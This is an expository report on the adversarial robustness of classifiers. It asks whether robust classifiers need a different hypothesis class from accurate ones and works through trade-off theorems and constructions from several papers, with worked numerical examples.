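# Do robust classifiers need a different hypothesis class from accurate ones?

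## The question and the terms it needs

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, for example "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Accuracy on ordinary inputs gives little protection. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) reported in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that the best defence at the time was less than 50% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, when the images were altered very slightly. Ordinary networks scored above 95% on the unaltered images.

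One possible explanation is that the training methods choose from the wrong set of functions. A learning algorithm picks a function from a family that its designer fixes in advance, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a given size. This family is called its hypothesis class. A class may contain accurate classifiers but none that are also robust. In that case more data and better training will not help, and the designer has to change the class.

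### Two circles

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a two-dimensional example. Points with one label lie on a circle of radius r₁, and points with the other label lie on a larger circle of radius r₂ with the same centre. The classifier's boundary has to run through the ring between them.

Suppose the boundary must be a polygon. Seen from the centre, a single side covers the widest angle when it touches the inner circle at its midpoint and reaches the outer circle at both ends. Half of that angle has cosine r₁/r₂, so one side covers at most 2 arccos(r₁/r₂) of the full turn of 2π. The polygon therefore needs at least

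π / arccos(r₁/r₂)

sides. Now let an adversary move every point by up to ε in any direction. The inner circle swells into a band that reaches out to r₁ + ε, the outer circle into a band that reaches in to r₂ − ε, and the boundary has to fit into what remains. The same argument gives at least

π / arccos((r₁ + ε)/(r₂ − ε))

sides. For r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 3 the first formula gives 2.55, so a triangle will do. With ε = 0.9 the second gives 7.14, and the smallest polygon that works is an octagon. The count climbs steeply towards the end: four sides suffice at ε = 0.5, but ε = 0.99 takes 23. At ε = 1 the bands touch, and no boundary of any shape can separate them.

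Polygons matter here because ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, have decision boundaries made of straight segments when their inputs are points in the plane. Each unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, so the network cuts the plane into regions and computes a linear function on each. The boundary has at most one segment per region, and a network with ℓ layers of h units has at most on the order of h^(2ℓ) regions. A network too small to produce eight segments can separate the two circles but cannot do so robustly at ε = 0.9.

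Khoury and Hadfield-Menell extend the argument to spheres in d dimensions, where the number of regions that a nearly maximally robust network needs grows exponentially with d. This does not by itself require exponentially many parameters, because a deep network can have very many regions for its size, as the expression h^(2ℓ) indicates.

### Definitions

Let x be an input, y its label, and D the distribution of the pairs (x, y). A *hypothesis class* H is a set of functions h from inputs to labels. For the circles task, one hypothesis class is all triangles, with one label inside and the other outside, and another is all circles around the common centre.

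The *standard error* of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels an unperturbed input:

err(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y].

Any triangle that runs through the ring has standard error 0.

The *perturbation set* U(x) contains the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. It is usually a ball, U(x) = {z : ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε}, and in the circles task it is a disc of radius ε around the point. For images, researchers often measure distance with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any coordinate. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can shift every pixel value by up to 0.1 at once.

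The *robust error* is the probability that the adversary can find a mistake somewhere in the perturbation set. In the form that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, use, it is

rob(h) = P[h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)].

The triangle that lies as far as possible from both circles is equilateral, with sides 4/3 from the centre. With ε = 0.9, the adversary can push every point of the inner circle and about 30% of the outer circle across a side. If the points are spread evenly and the two labels are equally common, this triangle has a standard error of 0 and a robust error of about 65%. A well-placed octagon has standard and robust errors of 0. Robust error is never lower than standard error as long as x belongs to its own perturbation set.

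The formula above compares h(z) with the label of the original input, while another definition compares it with the true label of z. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls the first notion "constant-in-the-ball" and the second "exact-in-the-ball". The two can differ near a true boundary. Suppose the correct label on the number line is positive to the right of 0 and negative to the left, and the classifier is right everywhere. At x = 0.05 with ε = 0.1, the adversary can move the input to −0.05, which is an error under the first definition but not the second. Bubeck and colleagues introduce robust learning with the second formula and then prove their theorems with the first. The two agree whenever no perturbation changes the true label, which is the case most of the theory is meant to cover. In this report, robust error always has the first meaning.

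The *separation* of a dataset is the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, which here is r₂ − r₁ = 2. The *robustness ratio* is the perturbation radius ε divided by half the separation. When ε = 0.9, the ratio is 0.9. A robust fit is possible only if the ratio is below 1.

*Capacity* is a loose word for how rich a class is. Parameter count is one measure of it. Another is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way:

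VC(H) = the largest k for which some x₁, …, x_k receive all 2^k labellings from members of H.

Circles around a fixed centre have VC dimension 1. A circle can include or exclude any single point other than the centre, but it cannot include the farther of two points while excluding the nearer. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. VC dimension often grows with the number of parameters, but not always. Classifiers that label each point x on the number line by the sign of sin(θx) have a single parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension.

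Most classifiers compute a numerical score g(x) and take the label from its sign. The *Lipschitz constant* of g is the largest change in score per unit of change in input:

L = the supremum of |g(x) − g(z)| / ‖x − z‖ over all pairs x ≠ z.

If g gives x the right sign, no perturbation smaller than |g(x)|/L can flip that sign, where L is the Lipschitz constant of g. In the circles task, the score g(x) = ‖x‖ − 2 has L = 1. It equals −1 on the inner circle and +1 on the outer one, so the adversary has to move a point by at least 1 to change its predicted label.

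### Four ways to end up without a robust classifier

When training yields an accurate classifier that is not robust, the task may have no classifier that is both robust and accurate. Such a classifier may exist but lie outside the hypothesis class. Or the class may contain one, but finding it takes more data or computation than finding one that is only accurate.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, rejects the first possibility for images because people appear to classify them robustly. This is reasonable evidence for tasks that people do well, and weaker evidence for others. Bubeck and colleagues also appeal to human vision but concede that people make some errors under attack. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, place no restriction on the hypothesis class and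 compare the classifier with the lowest robust error to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible standard error. Under regularity conditions on the data, the two classifiers' boundaries lie within a distance of order √ε of each other, or of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, so requiring robustness moves the boundary only slightly. The lowest attainable robust error may still be high, for instance where the two labels overlap heavily.

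If a robust classifier does exist, Nakkiran lists three hypotheses for why training fails to produce it:

- (A) Learning a robust classifier takes more samples than learning a standard one.
- (B) Learning a robust classifier takes more computation.
- (C) A robust classifier must itself be more complex, for example have more capacity, than a standard one.

Hypotheses (A) and (B) concern learning, while (C) concerns only the task and the classifiers and would hold even for a learner with unlimited data and time. Nakkiran credits (A) to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) and (B) to Bubeck and colleagues. For (C), he constructs tasks on which simple classifiers can be accurate but never robust.

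Bubeck and colleagues had earlier listed four possibilities: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. Their list omits hypothesis (C). *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019), which absorbed Nakkiran's note, uses five "worlds". In the added world, robust classifiers exist but none runs efficiently, which is hypothesis (C) with all polynomial-time classifiers as the hypothesis class.

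Nakkiran's three hypotheses can overlap, unlike the four possibilities that Bubeck and colleagues call mutually exclusive. In his example, an architecture contains robust networks, but stochastic gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of training, only ever arrives at simple ones. This failure counts under (B), because the algorithm is too weak to find the robust networks, and also under (C), because the networks it can reach are too simple to be robust. (A) and (C) can hold together as well, since a designer who enlarges the class until it contains a robust classifier may then find that the larger class needs more data.

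### What the class contains and what the learner finds

Learning theory has a standard way to keep these failures apart. Let ĥ be the classifier that a learner picks from H after seeing a finite sample. Its robust error splits into two parts:

rob(ĥ) = min over h in H of rob(h) + [rob(ĥ) − min over h in H of rob(h)].

The first part is the *approximation error*, the lowest error that any member of the class achieves. It depends on the task and the class, not on the sample size. The bracket is the *estimation error*, which arises because the learner has only a sample instead of the whole distribution. A larger class may lower the approximation error and cannot raise it, but it tends to raise the estimation error because more candidates can fit the sample by chance. The split assumes a proper learner, which must output a member of H, whereas an improper learner may output any predictor.

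For polygons with at most seven sides on the circles task, the approximation error is 0 when measured with standard error, but above 0 when measured with robust error at ε = 0.9, and a larger sample will not reduce it. Hypothesis (C) is a claim of this kind. Hypothesis (A) concerns the estimation error. Schmidt and colleagues prove a gap in sample size that remains for any model family, so changing the class would not close it. Hypothesis (B) does not fit neatly into either part, because the formula assumes that the learner can find the best fit to its sample, and according to (B) it cannot.

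An adversary does not always raise the theoretical bound on how many samples are enough for learning. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) give every classifier in a class a third output, "always wrong", at each input where the adversary can make the classifier output either label. They then compute the VC dimension of the modified class, which determines the bound. For linear classifiers in d dimensions and the usual norm-bounded adversaries, it is still d + 1. For other classes, they show that it can be arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary VC dimension.

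### "Different" need not mean "larger"

The octagon seems to support hypothesis (C), which is about more capacity, but only if the boundary must have straight sides. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that adding a third coordinate, x₁² + x₂², to each point (x₁, x₂) lets a flat plane separate the two circles, however close they are. In the original plane, that boundary is a circle. The circle of radius 2 withstands every perturbation smaller than 1, and describing it takes three numbers (two for the centre and one for the radius), compared with sixteen for the corners of an octagon.

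The class of circles with a fixed centre has VC dimension 1. Triangles form a richer class by this measure, because they can produce every possible labelling of at least three points, yet no triangle is robust at ε = 0.9. Bubeck and colleagues make a similar point about an experiment in which neural networks had adversarial examples at most points of two concentric spheres. A linear model on the norm of the input solves that task robustly, so the difficulty comes from the network structure rather than the task.

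Sometimes the class need not change. Among circles around the common centre, any radius between 1 and 3 gives standard error 0, but only radii between 1.9 and 2.1 also give robust error 0 at ε = 0.9. The robust classifiers are in the same class but take up only a tenth of the range. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) builds on the same contrast for linear classifiers, where the set that is both accurate and robust can be much smaller than the set that is merely accurate. The learner then already has the right class but needs enough data to find a classifier in the smaller set.

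## Whether a robust and accurate classifier exists at all

Changing the hypothesis class can help only if some class contains a classifier that is both accurate and robust. On some tasks, no such classifier exists. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give a minimal example with two equally common inputs. One always has label 0 and the other always label 1, and they are closer together than the perturbation radius. A classifier that labels both correctly has standard error 0 but robust error 1, because the adversary can turn each input into the other. A classifier that gives every input the same label has standard and robust errors of 1/2, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

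Chowdhury and Urner also prove when this conflict disappears. The lowest robust error any classifier can reach equals the lowest standard error if and only if some Bayes classifier has no data (strictly, data with probability zero) within the perturbation radius of its boundary.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst perturbation it can find for each example, lowered accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training, but 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after adversarial training with ℓ∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They then constructed a task on which some such loss is unavoidable.

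The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, any one of these d features has the same sign as y only about 51% of the time. Their average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so it has the same sign as y 99.87% of the time.

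If the adversary can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, it can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature. This moves each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features have the same distribution as those of an example with the opposite label. The classifier that averages them is then right only 0.13% of the time. The first feature is less accurate when there is no attack, but it is always +1 or −1, so a change of at most 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

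Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with standard error at most δ has robust accuracy (one minus robust error) of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ.

To see why, let u be the classifier's error rate on examples whose first feature agrees with the label, and v its error rate on examples whose first feature disagrees. The classifier's standard error is then pu + (1 − p)v. After the attack, an example whose first feature agrees with its label looks like an unaltered example of the opposite label whose first feature disagrees. The classifier labels the attacked example correctly exactly when it would mislabel the unaltered one, so its accuracy under attack is pv + (1 − p)u. Since p is at least 1/2, this accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error.

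For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Because robust accuracy also cannot exceed standard accuracy, no classifier has more than 95% robust accuracy. The classifier that uses only x₁ reaches that limit. The task therefore has a fairly robust classifier, but no robust classifier that is nearly as accurate as the best non-robust one.

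Later papers disagree about the scope of this theorem. Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers, while Nakkiran reads it as a task for which no good robust classifier exists. Nakkiran's reading matches the original theorem, which covers "any classifier" and whose proof uses only the probabilities with which the classifier outputs each label. A second theorem covers support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to leave a wide margin. For η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975, ordinary training gives such a machine more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it standard and robust accuracy of p. Because the first theorem applies to all classifiers, a richer hypothesis class cannot avoid its limit, as it might if the theorem applied only to linear ones.

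The evidence that real data resemble this task is weaker. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels only weakly correlated with the label, and adversarial training dropped those pixels. Adding weakly correlated pixels to an ordinary classifier raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. This is the mechanism of the theorem, but an experiment with linear classifiers cannot rule out that a non-linear classifier would have been both accurate and robust.

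### A robust classifier built from distances

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on image data. They prove that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart, and they measure the distance between classes in four datasets.

Suppose there are two labels. Let X₊ and X₋ be the sets of all inputs that can occur with each label, let s be the separation between them, and let dist(x, X₊) be the distance from x to the nearest member of X₊. The classifier takes its label from the sign of

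g(x) = [dist(x, X₋) − dist(x, X₊)] / s.

The classifier assigns each input to the nearer class. An input x in X₊ is at distance 0 from X₊ and at least s from X₋. If the adversary moves x by ε, each distance changes by at most ε, by the triangle inequality, so x is now at most ε from X₊ and at least s − ε from X₋. As long as ε is below s/2, X₊ is still nearer and the label does not change. The same argument works for X₋, so standard and robust error are both 0 whenever the robustness ratio is below 1.

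The same result follows from the Lipschitz constant of g. The distance from x to each class changes by at most one unit per unit of movement, so g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/s. Since |g(x)| is at least 1 on the data, no perturbation smaller than s/2 can flip the sign. For the two circles, the boundary is again the circle of radius 2. With more than two labels, the classifier picks the nearest class.

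The proof places no restriction on the hypothesis class and assumes full knowledge of X₊ and X₋. It does not establish how large a network must be to represent g, although Yang and colleagues construct accurate and robust networks for some of the datasets.

### How far apart image classes are

Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances between images with different labels, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some of ImageNet's categories). They call data "r-separated" when examples with different labels are at least 2r apart, so r is half the separation. The table gives full distances, and its robustness ratios use the training set's separation.

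| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

All four ratios are below 1. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues used a larger radius of 0.3, which gives a ratio of 0.81, still below 1.

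The SVHN figures leave out two identical images with conflicting labels and one very noisy image, out of 73,257 training images. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Two identical images with different labels have a separation of 0, and every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. These cases are too rare to affect the error rate much.

The networks that Yang and colleagues trained were much less robust than the distance-based classifier would be. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% standard accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. Their most robust network, trained with TRADES and dropout, reached 84.7% and 52.3%. TRADES penalises changes in the output near each training image, and dropout switches off random units during training. Networks with smoother outputs tended to be more robust. The average local Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10 test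 images was 426 after ordinary training, 26 after adversarial training and 13 after TRADES at its strongest setting without dropout. Yang and colleagues blame the remaining gap on training methods, which leave networks insufficiently smooth or make them generalise poorly from a finite training set.

### Why a finite sample does not settle it

The theorem requires the whole distribution to be separated, but the measurements come from particular images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if images from different classes do come closer together, they must be too rare to appear in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those test sets should still be possible. Extending the conclusion to the whole distribution requires assuming that the sampled images are representative of everything that can occur.

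Yang and colleagues also reply to Tsipras and colleagues. In the task with many weak features, the classes are not separated, because the normal distributions extend without limit and the first feature is sometimes wrong. The bound also holds only if the adversary can move each weak feature by at least the full distance between its two class means. The usual radii for images are well below half the measured separation, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

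This reply compares a distance between class means with a distance between sampled examples, and the two can be very different. Suppose a sample has 60,000 examples from the task above, with 10,000 weak features and ε = 0.06. For two examples with different labels, the difference in any one weak feature has a standard deviation of about 1.4 and exceeds 4 in size with a probability of roughly 0.5%, so about 47 of the 10,000 features should differ by that much. The chance that a given pair has no such feature is around 4 in 10²¹, and the sample has only about 900 million pairs with different labels. The sample is therefore almost certain to have an ℓ∞ separation above 4 and a robustness ratio below 0.03, which is lower than any in the table.

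A distance-based classifier built from those 60,000 examples would have a robust error of 0 on them. On new examples its robust error would be at least 5%, because the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier. Measuring distances from a separate test set to the training set would not reveal the problem, because they would be just as large. In high dimensions, even examples with the same label are usually far apart in this norm, so large distances in a sample are weak evidence of how close the classes come to each other. The measurements show that some function fits these particular images robustly, but not whether any function does so for the distribution they came from.

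The other evidence for images is human vision, which Nakkiran takes as proof that robust classifiers exist. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people don't respond to. If so, human vision is evidence that a robust classifier can be about as accurate as a person, but not that it can be as accurate as the best network.

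### How far robustness moves the boundary

When classes overlap, no classifier reaches a robust error of 0, but we can still ask how much the best robust classifier differs from the most accurate one. The theorem by Morris and colleagues bounds the distance between the two classifiers' boundaries, with no restriction on the hypothesis class.

Let ρ₀(x) and ρ₁(x) be the densities of inputs with labels 0 and 1, each weighted by how common the label is. The Bayes classifier picks the label with the higher density, so its boundary lies where the two are equal. The theorem assumes the following:

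- Both densities are continuous, and near the boundary they change at a bounded rate.
- At every point, at least one of them is positive.
- The gap between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.
- The boundary is locally the graph of a function with bounded slope, so it may have corners but no cusps.

Within any fixed bounded region, the distance is then at most of order √ε. For Euclidean perturbations, it is at most of order ε if the boundary also has no corners and its direction changes at a bounded rate.

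The proof starts at the point where the robust classifier's region for label 1 extends farthest beyond that of the Bayes classifier, by a distance D. Label 0 is more common there, by an amount of order D, so cutting a ball of radius r out of the region at that point lowers the robust error by about that much per unit of volume. The cut also creates new boundary for the adversary to exploit, which raises the robust error by order ε/r per unit of volume. Because the robust classifier is already optimal, the decrease cannot exceed the increase, so D is at most of order ε/r. If the Bayes boundary has corners, r has to be about as small as D, which gives D ≤ ε/D up to constants, so D is at most of order √ε. If the boundary is smooth, r can stay fixed as ε shrinks, so D is at most of order ε.

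An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is almost uninformative in high dimensions. For ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000, it gives 0.995. The exponent in the new bound does not depend on d, but the constant does, and it typically grows polynomially with d.

The version for finite data is much more demanding. It requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) samples, where d is the input dimension and C lies between 3/2 and 3. With ε = 0.1 and d = 10, even C = 3/2 means around 10¹⁵ samples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 dimensions. This version also requires both densities to stay above some positive value throughout a bounded domain, which means that every input there can occur with either label.

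The theorem's assumptions exclude the separated classes that Yang and colleagues study, even with infinite data. The two densities are equal on the Bayes boundary and at least one is positive there, so both are positive. Inputs with different labels therefore occur arbitrarily close together, so the theorem cannot confirm or refute the claim that image classes are separated.

It also measures the distance between boundaries, which can be small even when robust error is high. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, more than 99% of inputs lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.06 of the Bayes boundary. An adversary with that radius can fool the Bayes classifier on almost every input, even though the boundary has not moved.

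Conversely, two classifiers can have similar errors and very different boundaries. Chowdhury and Urner describe inputs spread evenly over two rectangles, side by side. Suppose each rectangle is 2 units high, the gap between them is 2 units wide, and label 1 has a probability of 51% in the upper halves and 49% in the lower halves. The most accurate classifier splits both rectangles with a horizontal line. Its standard error is 49%, and its robust error at a perturbation radius of 0.05 is about 51.6%. A vertical line through the gap has standard and robust errors of 50%. The vertical line is therefore more robust and one percentage point less accurate, yet the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs. This example does not meet the assumptions of Morris and colleagues, because the gap contains no inputs and the label probabilities jump at the horizontal line.

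Chowdhury and Urner bound the errors themselves. Let Φ(ε) be the probability that a random input lies within ε of the Bayes boundary. The Bayes classifier's robust error exceeds its standard error by at most Φ(ε), because perturbations of size at most ε cannot change its prediction on inputs farther from the boundary. No classifier has a robust error below the Bayes classifier's standard error. The most robust classifier therefore has a standard error within Φ(ε) of the lowest possible. The bound requires no smoothness assumption and holds in any dimension, but it is useful only when few inputs lie near the boundary.

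### Letting the radius vary with the input

In the two-point example and in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the adversary can move inputs into the other class. After the attack on the weak features, more than 99% of inputs would more likely have the opposite label if they had occurred naturally. Robust error is defined using the original label, so a classifier that follows those probabilities is counted as wrong. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls perturbations that change the true class "relevant" and all others "irrelevant", and warns that results can seem contradictory when they use different definitions of robustness.

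Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the data should determine which label changes count as mistakes, and that the radius should therefore vary with the input. A single radius can be a poor fit even when the classes are separated. In their example from the 2021 paper, two points with different labels lie at heights 0.9 and 1.1 on the left, and another such pair lies at 0.9 and 2 on the right. The left pair limits the radius to 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is perfectly robust at that radius, but it passes 0.1 from the lower point on the right, where it could stay 0.55 from both points. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) independently argues that a large radius reduces accuracy where the classes are close, while a small one gives up robustness where they are far apart.

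Chowdhury and Urner use a Bayes classifier as the reference and, like the distance-based classifier, have it give each point in the gaps between classes the label of the nearer class. Around each input, they find the largest ball on which the reference classifier's label stays constant. Any other classifier counts as wrong at that input if it mislabels the input or changes its label within the ball. Under this definition, the reference classifier's error equals its standard error, so the trade-off disappears on every task.

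The conflict between robustness and accuracy disappears only because the definition of robustness has changed, and the attacker is no weaker. In the two-point example, each radius shrinks to half the distance between the points, so the accurate classifier counts as robust. An attacker who can move an input the whole distance can still change its predicted label. The fixed radius is therefore still the relevant one for someone defending a system against an attacker of known strength.

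A learner has no access to the reference classifier, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate it from the training set. They give each training example a ball whose radius is half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so balls with different labels never overlap. The learner trains on random points from these balls, each labelled like the example at the centre of its ball. Chowdhury and Urner prove that if each input has only one possible label, the standard error of the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, still approaches 0 as the sample grows. The sample size their proof requires grows exponentially with the dimension.

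## Tasks where simple classifiers are accurate but never robust

Nakkiran constructs two tasks for which some classifier is both accurate and robust, but no classifier in a simpler class is robust. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier is both accurate and robust. If images resemble Nakkiran's tasks, then the structure of the networks, not the images, explains why networks lose accuracy when researchers make them robust.

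### Ten thousand weak votes

In Construction 1, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has n coordinates. Each coordinate independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, which output the sign of w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ for some weights w₁, …, wₙ. The adversary can change every coordinate by up to ε = 1/2.

When n = 10,000 and every coordinate has weight 1, the classifier takes a majority vote. The product y·xᵢ has mean 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 and variance just below 1, so the sum over all coordinates has mean 200 and a standard deviation of about 100. The vote is wrong when this sum is negative, which is about two standard deviations below its mean and happens about 2.3% of the time. No classifier has a lower error on unperturbed inputs, because all coordinates are equally informative.

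The adversary moves each coordinate by 1/2 towards the wrong label. This shifts the sum by 5,000, or fifty standard deviations, so the majority vote is almost always wrong. Even at ε = 0.02, the shift is 200 and the vote is wrong half the time, and at ε = 0.04 it is wrong 97.7% of the time. Random changes do far less damage because they mostly cancel. Adding independent uniform noise between −1/2 and 1/2 to every coordinate raises the error only from 2.3% to about 2.7%.

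Rounding each coordinate to 1 or −1 before taking the majority vote makes the classifier robust. Every unaltered coordinate is 1 or −1, so a change smaller than 1 cannot flip its sign, and rounding recovers the original input exactly. The classifier's robust error is therefore 2.3%, the same as its standard error.

In Construction 1, no data lie between −1 and 1, so a classifier can undo the attack by rounding. Rounding would not help on the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because its normally distributed features leave no gap between the labels.

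A linear classifier can also use the gap, but only by putting all its weight on one coordinate. Changes smaller than 1 cannot flip that coordinate's sign, so the classifier's robust error equals its standard error, 49%.

### Why every linear classifier fails

Let zᵢ = y·xᵢ, which is 1 if coordinate i agrees with the label and −1 if it does not. The most damaging perturbation moves each coordinate by ε in the direction that its weight makes harmful. This lowers the score in favour of the correct label by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The classifier is therefore right under attack only if

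w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ > ε‖w‖₁.

The left side has a mean of at most 0.02‖w‖₁, so it must exceed its mean by at least (ε − 0.02)‖w‖₁. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent bounded variables strays that far, and it gives

robust accuracy ≤ exp(−(ε − 0.02)² ‖w‖₁² / (2‖w‖₂²)),

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. The ratio ‖w‖₁²/‖w‖₂² measures how many coordinates the classifier relies on. It is n when the weights are all equal and 1 when a single coordinate has all the weight. It is never below 1, so every linear classifier has a robust accuracy of at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²/2).

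Nakkiran's note mistakenly gives the mean of zᵢ as 0.01 instead of 0.02, and it states the theorem for all radii between 0.01 and 1. The theorem is false between 0.01 and 0.02. At ε = 0.015, for example, the majority vote keeps an average margin of 0.005 per coordinate after the attack, so its robust error approaches 0 as n grows. The proof holds for radii above 0.02 once the mean is corrected.

The general bound is weak at ε = 1/2. It guarantees a robust error of at least 1 − exp(−0.48²/2), or about 0.11, and a robust error of 11% would be an excellent result on CIFAR-10. A simpler argument gives a stronger bound. The classifier is right under attack only if the share of the total weight on coordinates that favor the correct label exceeds (1 + ε)/2 = 0.75, but the mean of this share is at most 0.51. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean 0.51 exceeds 0.75 with probability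 at most 0.51/0.75 = 0.68, so every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 32%. A classifier that uses a single coordinate has a robust error of 49%, so the lowest robust error in the class is between 32% and 49%.

### A trade-off that belongs to the class

Nakkiran also proves a trade-off for linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1. If k of the weights are 1, the ratio ‖w‖₁²/‖w‖₂² equals k, and the robust accuracy is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2). The standard error is at least 0.49^k, because the classifier is certainly wrong when all k coordinates disagree with the label. Both expressions shrink exponentially with k, so raising 0.49^k to the right power makes them equal. That power is

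γ = (ε − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49)),

and it follows that

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1.

At ε = 1/2, γ is about 0.16. The table compares the theorem's lower bound with the actual errors.

| Coordinates with weight 1 | Standard error | Robust error at ε = 1/2 | Theorem's lower bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 11% |
| 5 | 48% | 80% | 11% |
| 101 | 42% | above 99.99% | 13% |
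| 10,000 | 2.3% | practically 100% | 46% |

The trade-off is worse than the theorem implies because 0.49^k greatly underestimates the standard error. With 101 coordinates, the classifier is still wrong 42% of the time but has already lost almost all its robustness.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness on this task comes entirely from using only linear classifiers. The rounded majority vote has the lowest possible standard error, and its robust error is no higher than that. Someone who trained only linear classifiers might mistake the conflict for a property of the task.

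### Whether rounding is too easy a repair

Nakkiran concedes that readers may find Construction 1 unsatisfying, because the "complex" classifier only rounds its input before applying the simple one. Rounding removes every perturbation only because the inputs are binary, and pixel values have no comparable gap between them.

Rounding the inputs first does not increase capacity by the usual measures. Linear classifiers without a constant term have n weights and VC dimension n, with or without rounding. A ReLU network can do the rounding at ε = 1/2 with two hidden units per coordinate. Construction 1 therefore shows that a robust classifier may need a different class, but not that it needs a much larger one.

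Nakkiran says his examples are the first he knows of where a robust classifier must be more complex than an accurate one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already described a similar case. Its inputs are square images with d pixels, each with one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in images with a vertical line, and darker by a in images with a horizontal line.

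Without the difference in brightness, the vertical-line images and the horizontal-line images add up to the same uniform image, so any linear score has the same average on both and no linear classifier can separate them. A linear classifier therefore has to rely on brightness, and Fawzi and colleagues show that linear classifiers with no errors withstand an average Euclidean perturbation of at most a√d. With four pixels and a = 0.05, this is 0.1. The two kinds of image are about 1.43 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearer class withstands any perturbation up to 0.71. A quadratic classifier can use products of pixels, so it responds to the direction of the line, and fooling it takes a clearly visible change. The a√d bound covers only linear classifiers with zero standard error, whereas Nakkiran's theorem covers all linear classifiers.

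*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves a similar gap without binary inputs. It uses sparse coding, a common model of images, text and speech in which each input combines a few patterns from a large dictionary. A hidden vector z has d entries, about k of which are non-zero, with k smaller than √d. The input is a rotated copy of z plus noise, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights of similar size.

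A linear classifier can compute this sum, so it can easily reach high standard accuracy. But its weight vector has length of order √d, while the sum is typically of order 1. An adversary can therefore flip the sign by moving the input a distance of order 1/√d along the weight vector, even though the signal has length of order 1. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the neural tangent kernel (a linearised version of their network) all fail against perturbations of a size that a two-layer ReLU network withstands almost perfectly after adversarial training.

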